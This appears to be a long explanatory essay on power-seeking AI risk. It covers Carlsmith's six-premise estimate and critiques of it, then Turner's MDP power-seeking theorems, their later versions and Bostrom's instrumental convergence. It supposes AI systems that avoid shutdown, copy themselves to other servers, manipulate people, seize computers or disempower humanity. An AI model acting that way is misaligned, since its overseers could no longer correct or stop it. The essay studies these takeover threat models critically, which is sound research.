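Twelve invited reviewers also gave estimates, the earliest in 2021. Half put the overall risk at 2 percent or less. The lowest figure was Thorstad's 0.00002 percent, and the highest was above 77 percent, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The table shows four of the others: Leopold Aschenbrenner, the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous reviewer and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The last column comes from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, whom the company Good Judgment recruited to rate the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI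 an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) reports their final figures from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Aschenbrenner | Wallace | Anonymous | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 10% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 30% | 80% | 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 95% | 10% | 90% | 25% |
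| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | no answer | 70% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% | 65% | 1% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both arrived at an overall probability of 2 percent, but from very different estimates for the individual premises. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, but thought that high-impact failures would almost certainly follow if the earlier premises held. The anonymous reviewer expected that people would build the systems but prevent the failures.

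The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did and gave the last three much lower ones. Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat, because he had not found their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how well their record on short-term questions predicts their accuracy on long-term ones. He also considered the Catastrophe premise largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority.

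That last point is fair, but it explains little of the gap. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's 95 percent instead of their 40 percent, the product of their figures would have risen from about 0.2 percent to about 0.5 percent. The bigger disagreement is over High-impact failures and Disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figures multiply to 26 percent and the superforecasters' to 1.25 percent. So the main dispute is over whether people would contain AI systems that had started to seek power.

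### How misaligned is "misaligned"?

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it by misjudging a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. If an AI runs an electrical grid for two towns and faulty objectives lead it to cut off one of them during certain storms, it is misaligned and could do real harm, but it is not trying to gain or keep power. Carlsmith therefore uses a narrower term, "PS-misaligned", for systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend.

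Other writers use "misaligned" differently. Thorstad notes that Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply it to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, while Leonard Dung applies it to models whose goals differ from the ones their designers wanted. Thorstad describes a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. On a definition like Ngo and Bales's, the system is misaligned because its goal is undesirable, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity to achieve that goal.

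If "misaligned" includes the tea system, the 2025 version of Alignment difficulty is easy to believe, because getting a machine's values exactly right is harder than getting them slightly wrong. But it then gives little support to High-impact failures, the premise that some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans on a large scale. A reader who accepts Alignment difficulty with the tea system in mind, and High-impact failures with a ruthless machine in mind, is using "misaligned" in two senses.

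Thorstad suggests two stronger senses that would better support the argument. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", a system may consider disempowerment as bad as we would want it to, but it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the disempowerment.

The tea system could fall into the second group more easily than it seems. Suppose it counts human disempowerment as a loss of a billion units and each extra cup of tea as a gain of one. A billion and one extra cups outweigh that loss if every cup counts the same however many came before, but no number of cups does if the value of tea levels off after the first few million. So whether an error is "slight" depends on how the system values very large quantities as well as how it values one cup.

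The full 2021 wording avoids part of this problem because its Alignment difficulty premise requires systems that would actually seek power. It still doesn't specify how much power. An AI office assistant that quietly copied itself to a second server to avoid an interruption would be PS-misaligned, even if it would refuse to hurt anyone. Carlsmith allows for this, noting that developers might remove a system's most harmful ways of seeking power without removing all of them.

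Alignment difficulty therefore requires only systems that would take some power without permission. High-impact failures requires more, though perhaps not ruthlessness, since many systems with modest aims could together do a trillion dollars of damage. Disempowerment probably requires at least some systems that would accept the loss of human control to achieve their aims, so it needs Thorstad's stronger senses. The argument allows for this increase if a forecaster assesses each premise with the milder systems still in mind. But the risk estimate will be too high if the forecaster starts picturing the worst systems at High-impact failures without having estimated how likely they are.

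Thorstad accepts that training can produce wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. He doubts that such errors would become catastrophic in systems that understand far more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering.

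This is some evidence that a capable model will not misread an instruction as crudely as Russell's machine does. It is weak evidence about the model's goals, since Häggström's paperclip maximizer could have given the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that a system aiming to disempower people would have no reason to tell them.

The degree of misalignment also affects premises that do not mention it. Aschenbrenner gave Catastrophe only 50 percent because he thought the values of AI systems that escaped correction would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than human ones. Two people could assign the same probabilities to all the earlier premises even if one expected subtle errors in the systems' values and the other expected extreme ones.

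### Three ways to lose power

"Disempowerment" has several meanings too. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from a simple argument that seems to make the premise almost automatic:

1. When one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others, plausibly including humans, will lose it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because steps 1 and 2 use "power" in different senses. Step 1 is true of *power over* someone, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, at least when that power is illegitimate. Step 2 is about *power to* do things. Carlsmith uses "power" in this second sense, to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents reach many kinds of objectives. Gaining this kind of power doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. For example, a researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains it, and so do the patients.

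Carlsmith makes Disempowerment a separate premise with its own probability, so he does not rely on this shortcut. But anyone who assigns that probability has to decide what counts as disempowerment, and Bales distinguishes three possibilities. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. (A basketball coach has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit, so they are not dominated.) Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build good lives, with food, shelter and friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

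These do not always occur together. An AI system might control many people's work by paying them well. On some views this would not be domination, and it could leave people better able to live as they like. Or humans might keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there while AI systems took the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity would then have no say over nearly all of civilization, though daily life could be excellent. Bales leaves open whether to call that disempowerment. Whether it is a catastrophe by Carlsmith's definition depends on what the AI systems do with the galaxy and on how much better humans would have done.

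Bales also considers how AI systems that had gained power, and did not care about human flourishing, might disempower people. One way is by controlling them, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This requires systems strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force must also serve the systems' goals better than trade. Countries often gain more from trading with one another than from fighting, and AI systems might likewise gain more from trading with humans, especially if humans had AI allies.

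The systems could also take the resources people live on. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because it could happen even if humans were neither useful nor threatening. But the systems would need what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. Grace's chess player lacks such goals because it cares only about the current game.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and pursue broadly scoped goals without limit, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagine. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. A single figure for Disempowerment, such as Carlsmith's 40 percent, includes a judgement about both whether the assumptions hold and whether disempowerment would follow from them.

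### Does multiplying six numbers give too low an answer?

If a forecaster is 90 percent sure of each of six premises, the product is about 53 percent, and at 99 percent each it is about 94 percent. Many people hesitate to be 99 percent sure of anything about the future. A forecaster who never goes above 90 percent can't get past about 53 percent with six premises, or about 35 percent with ten, however good the evidence is.

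Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75 percent.

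Yudkowsky identified three errors behind such estimates. People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier stages happened. Wins in the early states, for example, would be evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver thought in August. People also forget that the outcome may come about in other ways. Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's last stage never took place. Finally, people tend to give each stage a middling probability, so adding stages can push the estimate for almost any outcome towards zero.

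Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but considers that number much too low. He also worries about the multiple-stage fallacy, and uses three steps instead of six: 85 percent for Timelines, 95 percent for something like Alignment difficulty, and 95 percent for existential catastrophe given those two, which multiply to about 77 percent. Soares finds it more natural to treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Cappelen and colleagues do the reverse in their survival stories, where any one of four things going right is enough. The arithmetic is valid either way, and the choice of method depends on what one believes about the world.

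Kokotajlo's figures may illustrate the objection. His six probabilities multiply to about 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. Some of the difference may come from catastrophes that the premises do not cover. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1 percent was also about five times the product of their figures for the separate premises, but that gap may have a different cause. Their figures are medians, and the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians, even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three people rate two premises at 100 and 20 percent, 20 and 100 percent, and 20 and 20 percent. The median for each premise is 20 percent, so the medians multiply to 4 percent. But the three people's own products are 20, 20 and 4 percent, with a median of 20 percent.

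Carlsmith had anticipated much of this and agreed that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, a system could be deployed by accident, or someone might build one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore treated 5 percent as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

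Carlsmith also restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. Other versions estimated the probability that things would go well. These restatements are a limited check on his original estimate, because he deliberately kept the numbers consistent and, as he admitted, was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would be to give the three-premise version to people who had never seen the six-premise one.

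His other reply was that using fewer premises can also mislead, because a claim that looks like one step may require several things to be true. For example, someone who assigns a single probability to disempowerment may forget to ask whether force would work better than trade, or whether any system's goals would be broad enough to require most of Earth's resources. Leaving out a needed condition makes the estimate too high. Carlsmith thought that expanding the argument into many more premises might be valuable, but he did not attempt it.

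However, Bales's conditions can't simply be added to the product because, as he says explicitly, radical disempowerment doesn't require all of them. Some belong to one route and some to another. Listing routes can mislead in the opposite direction, as the title of a forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, suggests. Six independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster, give a 47 percent chance of disaster. A person who is reluctant to give any route less than a 10 percent chance can make almost any disaster look likely by listing enough routes.

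### When one forecaster uses two meanings

Splitting an argument into premises can show that two people disagree about a premise, but not that one person has read the same word differently at two steps. Suppose a forecaster believes that, once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, there is a 20 percent chance that humans lose control of everything, including Earth, and another 20 percent chance that they keep a flourishing Earth and lose only the rest of the galaxy. She is 95 percent sure that the first outcome would be a catastrophe and certain that the second would not be.

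| Meaning of "disempowerment" | Disempowerment | Catastrophe, given disempowerment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing everything, at both steps | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Either outcome, at both steps | 40% | 47.5% | 19% |
| Either outcome, then losing everything | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Losing everything, then either outcome | 20% | 47.5% | 9.5% |

It doesn't matter which meaning she chooses, as long as she keeps to it. If she switches, her answer doubles or halves. The 40 and 95 percent in the third row are also Carlsmith's own figures, and they would be consistent for someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance of losing everything. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether she holds that view or has switched meanings.

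Carlsmith knew that the premises were imprecise. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire for reviewers, warns that the claims are "imprecisely operationalized". In a footnote to the report, he acknowledges that people who disagree about a premise may interpret it differently, but replies that a single person can hold their own interpretation in mind. A careful person can do this, but the method has no way to check that they did. One superforecaster noticed the problem with "strategic awareness" and gave a separate set of answers for each of two definitions, which Carlsmith averaged for the public spreadsheet. This was a practical way to stop one person's answers from distorting the median, but the average does not answer the question under either definition.

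The superforecasters' survey included a question about whether their direct estimate of the risk differed from the product of their six numbers. A large difference might lead someone to notice a change of meaning, but it could also arise because forecasters didn't take the earlier premises into account when estimating the later ones. It would be more useful to ask forecasters to describe, next to each number, the mildest outcome they would count as satisfying the premise. Carlsmith encouraged others to write more exact versions of the premises, but warned that overly precise ones can cover too few of the scenarios people worry about.

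## Turner's power-seeking theorems and what they prove

Most of the arguments described so far rely on instrumental convergence, but for years it had only informal support. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro conjectured that very capable AI systems would tend to gain power, because power helps with many different goals. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, set out to formalize the conjecture mathematically.

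*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known power-seeking theorem. The paper proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The mathematics is correct, but it uses "optimal", "most" and "power" in technical senses that are narrower than the ordinary ones.

### An agent in a small world

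A finite Markov decision process, or MDP, is a simple model of an agent making one choice after another. It has finite lists of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen and an action is a direction to move. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent also sees the whole state, a condition called full observability.

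The agent collects the reward for each state it visits, but a reward t steps away counts for γ<sup>t</sup> of its full amount, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. The optimal value of a state s, written V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ), is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can achieve on average, starting from s with the reward function R. A policy that achieves this from every state is optimal.

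Suppose a robot stands at a junction. It can go to a shutdown station or into a hallway, and from the hallway it must go to room 1, 2 or 3. Shutdown and the rooms are end states, so the robot stays in whichever one it enters and collects the same reward at every step. With the junction and the hallway, that makes six states.

### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues start from a common philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In Bales's terms this is *power to*, not *power over* anybody. They measure it by asking how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

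POWER<sub>D</sub>(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E<sub>R∼D</sub>[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward for being in s, whatever it does next. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step.

For the robot, let D give each state its own random reward, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. The robot has no choices left after shutdown, so it gets 1/2 per step on average. From the hallway it can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the POWER of the hallway is 3/4. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Going into the hallway therefore seeks POWER compared with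 shutting down.

Under this definition, an action is power-seeking only in comparison with another action. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that explains the theory in plain words, Turner imagines a clown who steals millions of dollars from gangsters and then burns the money. It is unclear whether the clown sought power overall, but stealing the money was POWER-seeking and burning it threw POWER away.

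A weakness of this definition is that POWER depends on D. If D is certain to pick the reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has more POWER than any other state where the robot could be stuck. So Turner and colleagues needed a way to state that the hallway has more POWER for most choices of D.

### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a rule for counting them. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, keep its list of numbers, and reassign the numbers to the states in every possible order. They call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as disagree. In symbols, for two quantities f and g that depend on the reward function:

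f(R) ≥<sub>most</sub> g(R) means that, for every R,
#{R′ in the orbit of R : f(R′) > g(R′)} ≥ #{R′ in the orbit of R : f(R′) < g(R′)}

The symbol # means "the number of". Turner and colleagues apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions. A single reward function is the special case of a distribution with only one possible result.

This definition of "most" avoids the problem of infinitely many cases, because nobody has to say which numbers are likely. But it treats every reordering of the numbers as equally important, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people might be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. The definition is also weaker than the usual meaning of "most", since an even split satisfies it. They therefore give extra conditions under which the reverse claim fails, so that at least some orbits have a real majority.

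### The two main results

For a single reward function R, let P<sub>R</sub>(s, a, γ) be 1 if some optimal policy takes action a in state s, and 0 if none does. The first result compares two actions, a and a′. Suppose that the futures available after a contain a copy of the futures available after a′, meaning that swapping some states for others turns every course of events after a′ into one that could follow a. Then, under a condition about how the two sets of futures connect:

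P<sub>R</sub>(s, a, γ) ≥<sub>most</sub> P<sub>R</sub>(s, a′, γ), for every γ from 0 to 1

In words, the action that leaves more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Under a similar condition, it also seeks POWER for most distributions over reward functions. The copy has to be exact, so the robot's building doesn't qualify, because shutdown is one step away and the rooms are two steps away. It would qualify if the robot had to pass through a lobby to reach shutdown.

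The second result covers more environments, but only agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. For these agents only the long-run pattern matters, such as staying in a room for ever or going round a loop. Let A and B be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach from its starting state. Suppose that B contains a copy of A, and that the patterns in A and B share no states with any other pattern that could be best. Then:

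P<sub>R</sub>(B, average) ≥<sub>most</sub> P<sub>R</sub>(A, average)

Here P<sub>R</sub>(B, average) is 1 if some policy with the highest average reward ends up in B, and 0 otherwise. So optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is usually a single end state with no way out, and if there is anywhere else to end up, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

### Counting the robot's goals

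There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, to the robot's four end states. An agent that maximizes average reward goes to the state with reward 4, because it will stay there forever after a short journey. That state is shutdown in 6 of the 24 orderings and one of the rooms in the other 18, so the agent takes the hallway in those 18. Including the junction and the hallway in the reordering gives 720 orderings, and the agent takes the hallway in three quarters of those too.

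The proof can replace this counting with a swap. In any ordering where shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with room 1's makes room 1 best, so the robot should go into the hallway. Different orderings remain different after the swap, so at least as many orderings favour the hallway as favour shutdown. The remaining work is to extend this argument to loops, chance events and large environments. The swap alone proves only that shutdown can't be best in a majority of orderings, and the 2021 theorem doesn't guarantee a ratio of three to one.

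Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a Pac-Man position where going left means running into a ghost. Dying leads only to the "game over" screen, while going any other way keeps thousands of long-run patterns reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them do not resemble the game's usual score.

### How much depends on the list of states

The count of 18 out of 24 treats shutdown as a single state. Suppose instead that a reward function can distinguish several ways of being shut down, such as being switched off while facing north or facing south. The robot and the building are the same as before, but the count changes:

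| Ways of being shut down | Orderings of the rewards | Orderings that favour the hallway | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| 3 | 720 | 360 | 50% |
| 5 | 40,320 | 15,120 | 37.5% |

A commenter known as Ofer raised this problem on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. According to Turner's reply, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Ofer argued that POWER depends on arbitrary design choices unless the distribution of rewards is well chosen. Turner argued that the analyst doesn't get to choose the states, because they are determined by the agent's inputs and actions, together with how the environment works. An agent that sees the Pac-Man screen sees one "game over" screen. In the version of the post on his own website, titled *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner agrees that optimal policies would tend to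 die immediately if there really were 5 googolplex distinguishable versions of that screen. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros.) But whether there are that many versions depends on how the agent was built, and an agent playing Pac-Man does not have them.

Ofer's next example was a chatbot that sells things, whose state is all the text exchanged so far. Different series of messages always lead to different states, and every state has equally many continuations, so every state has the same POWER if rewards are independent and random. Turner agreed, and concluded that optimal policies in that environment have no particular tendencies. Ofer thought this missed the point, since a chatbot rewarded for customers' payments might do best by manipulating people and seizing control of computers. Turner answered that this would show only that one reward function favours taking over,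 not that most do.

Ofer then pointed out that adding a log of everything the agent has done turns any environment into a similar tree. It would be strange if a log that affects nothing could remove an agent's reason to avoid shutdown. Turner replied that once the log is part of the state, a reward function can reward any sequence of actions directly, and most reward functions then favor some sequences over others. The goals people would actually give an agent ignore the log, so an agent with those goals still has a reason to avoid shutdown.

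I think Turner is right about the mathematics here. But if the answer to the log is that realistic goals ignore it, then the conclusion depends on which goals are realistic, and the orbits were supposed to make it unnecessary to decide that.

### Foresight, sight and skill

The chance also depends on γ, the weight the robot gives to the future. With the random rewards used earlier, the hallway is the robot's best move with probability 1/2 + γ/4. That is about 75 percent when γ is close to 1. It falls to about 50 percent when γ is close to 0, because the robot then compares only the two possible next states, shutdown and the hallway itself.

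An optimal action can also lead to a state with less POWER than the alternative. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet with random rewards, north is the better move only a third of the time, because for most reward functions it is a detour. The original version of Turner's post claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. The researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that Turner had misread one of his own results, and he corrected the post.

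The theorems also assume that the agent observes its whole environment and acts optimally, which hardly any real system does. As Turner and colleagues point out about the second assumption, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you therefore have the power to win the lottery. They describe a state with 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup> actions, only two of which lead to two particular end states. POWER counts those end states as available, though a learning agent would almost certainly never find them. Irregular chance events, such as a ghost that moves at random, can also make it hard to find the exact copies that the theorems need.

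This limits what the theorems can support, but it doesn't make them wrong. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a later formal treatment, argues that a result with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to such a broad thesis.

### From the theorem to the title

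Turner and colleagues write in the conclusion of "Optimal policies tend to seek power" that they have not proved mathematically that a future superintelligence would seek power, though the title is easy to read as a forecast about advanced AI. They also say that they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow have both criticized the step from seeking POWER to disempowering others.

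But in the same discussion they suggest that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, and they conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner went further in a September 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked why maximizing an objective was a bad way to think about designing AI, Turner said his answer relied on the paper, and that only a very small set of objectives would avoid catastrophe. No theorem in the paper is about catastrophe, so inferring it from "most reorderings favour staying switched on" requires a bridge premise about what staying switched on would lead the agent to do to people.

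Ofer, who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper, argued that nobody should cite it as formally proving a core argument about AI alignment, because it gives no simple description of the environments it covers and no reason to think those are the ones that matter. Ofer also denied that it formalizes instrumental convergence in general, since the only convergent goal it seemed to address was self-preservation. Turner disagreed with nearly all of this and said the theorems had proved useful for reasoning about new environments. He agreed with the advice about citing the paper, but thought it was no longer worth repeating because the newer versions already had enough caveats.

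Another commenter on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* suggested giving the same theorems a different label. If we call irreversible changes bad, and keeping options open tends to be optimal, then the theorems seem to show that optimal agents tend to avoid irreversible changes, which sounds like good news. The paper has a similar example, in which a robot tends not to break a vase straight away because that would reduce its options. Turner replied that agents keep options open only to use them up later. That is a fair answer, but the commenter's broader worry was that people with opposite views about AI could each read the same mathematics as confirming their own, and I don't think the reply removes it.

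John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the post had the right notion of power but the wrong kind of model. An MDP treats the whole world as one undivided state, so it is hard to express the idea that two agents want the same resource, or that an agent controls one part of the world and not another. Wentworth preferred to start from strategy games. Players build and lose units all the time, but over a long game mostly the resource counts matter, so anyone who wants to influence the distant future competes for resources. Turner agreed with Wentworth but maintained that the theorems were still worth having.

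### "Practically irrelevant to alignment"

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of the post. He called it beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The theorems are about policies that are optimal for a reward function, but a system trained with rewards may not be aiming at reward at all.

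Turner once defended the study of optimal policies as a useful simplification. A critic replied that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation, so it was a different thing from a skilled agent, not an idealized version of one. Turner later admitted to the critic that he had been very wrong to disagree, and that not listening had made his work much less useful.

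Turner is still proud of the 2021 paper within its scope, though, and thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to a system that plans with a utility function of its own. The question then concerns the system's internal goals, which nobody chooses directly, rather than the reward function that developers write down. He also considers the 2022 sequel better for explaining the worry to other machine learning researchers, because it at least has a chance of applying to real systems.

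### Decision-makers that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumptions of optimal behaviour and full observability. They noticed that the swapping argument also works for agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing the agent's goal changes what the agent does.

Let θ be the setting that steers a decision procedure, such as a utility function or the reward function used in training. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in the set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some reordering φ always reverses a preference for A:

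if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

If there are n such reorderings, and they always produce different and permissible settings, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For the robot, A is shutdown and B is the three rooms. Swapping shutdown's reward with each room's in turn gives n = 3, so the 2022 theorem guarantees the ratio of 18 to 6, which the 2021 theorem did not guarantee.

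Turner and Tadepalli show that any procedure qualifies if the expected utility of outcomes determines its decisions. A simple learning algorithm that tries actions and tracks their rewards also qualifies. A procedure that always picks A, whatever its setting, does not, but one that picks an end state at random qualifies trivially. A robot that rolled a four-sided die would end up in a room three times out of four, and it would count as tending to seek power even though it isn't trying to do anything. "Seek" in the paper's title therefore requires much less than it does in a warning about AI.

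The new theorem needs a premise about what the setting steers, and its prediction can reverse depending on that premise. One example is Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game with five possible moves at the start. Suppose the player will die unless the first move is down. If the setting steers the choice of move, most settings favour one of the four fatal moves. But if it steers which distant outcome the player reaches, most settings favour going down, because most outcomes require staying alive.

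Anyone who applies the theorem to a real system has to show that training directs the system according to distant outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will increasingly do this. This is plausible, since people can direct a useful general-purpose system towards many different results. They also suggest that such systems would take power from humanity, but present this as speculation.

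The 2022 theorem handles realistic goals better than the older one. It allows an analyst to leave out settings that nobody would ever use, provided that the required reorderings produce only settings that remain. This partly answers the objection that developers don't choose reward functions at random, but the analyst has to check that the condition holds. If the only realistic settings for the robot give shutdown a high reward whenever somebody asks for it, swapping that reward with room 1's produces a setting that was left out, and the theorem no longer applies.

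### What training leaves open

Training narrows down a system's goals, so a result about most possible goals may not hold for the goals a trained system ends up with. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and they assume that the agent learns one of these goals. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

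Suppose the robot's training rewarded deliveries and penalized collisions, but never included shutdown or any of the three rooms. The training is then compatible with any rewards for those four end states. If the robot is equally likely to have learned any of the 24 orderings of these states, and it plans far ahead, it has a 75 percent chance of going into the hallway. The counting has a clearer purpose here than it did in 2021, because the uncertainty is about what the robot learned.

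Suppose instead that training did include shutdown, with a reward of 10, and that the robot could have learned any value from 0 to 10 for the unfamiliar rooms. Then every compatible goal makes shutdown at least as good as any room. Whether a trained system would avoid shutdown therefore depends on whether its training covered shutdown and on how it extends what it learned to unfamiliar places. This also assumes that the system learned a goal consistent with its rewards, which is close to a picture of training that Turner had already argued against in 2022.

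## From "power is useful for most goals" to "AI will disempower humanity"

Turner tried to formalize instrumental convergence, but most writers quote the prose version in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued that having certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Power is not on the list, but later writers have treated it as what the five have in common.

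Thorstad points out that this statement already contains an inference, and that even its conclusion is weaker than an argument for catastrophe requires. He separates three claims:

1. Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help to achieve many different goals in many situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, in an existential catastrophe.

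### What each claim adds

Goal Realization is easy to believe, and some definitions make it trivial. Gallow (2024) observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then more of it can't hurt. But this doesn't show that AI will seek power, since free birthday candles can't hurt either and nobody predicts that AI will hoard them. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

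Goal Pursuit is about what agents will do, so the drawbacks and risks of trying matter. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. He finds the common phrase that an AI "will be incentivised" to get something ambiguous. It can mean that having the thing would be useful, or that trying to get it would be rational. People often defend the first, weaker claim and then draw conclusions from the second.

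One reply is that a superintelligence could get resources or technology at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only partly right, because intelligence can reduce the time and energy a project takes, whether or not the agent minds using them.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds the claim that an AI would seek power to the point of ruining humanity. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month and would find a bank's money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could likewise find power useful, and even seek some, without being willing to ruin humanity to get it.

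Bostrom's argument about resources best supports this last claim. With advanced technology, an agent could launch one self-copying probe and eventually collect material from much of the observable universe. Acquiring more resources would then take so little effort that even a tiny benefit would justify it. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count indefinitely.

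Suppose this machine assigns a utility of 1 to having its 32 paperclips and 0 to not having them, and is already 99.99 percent sure that it has them. Further checking can then add at most 0.0001 to its expected utility. That is reason enough to take people's resources if the machine is indifferent to people, but not if it counts disempowering them as a loss of even 0.001. So the outcome depends on whether the machine gives people more than negligible weight, and no fact about the usefulness of resources can settle that.

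Bostrom also attached conditions that people tend to leave out when they cite him. His argument for unlimited expansion is about a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He says that agents that lack technology requiring few resources, or that compete with others of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile.

### Thorstad's objections to using Turner's theorem

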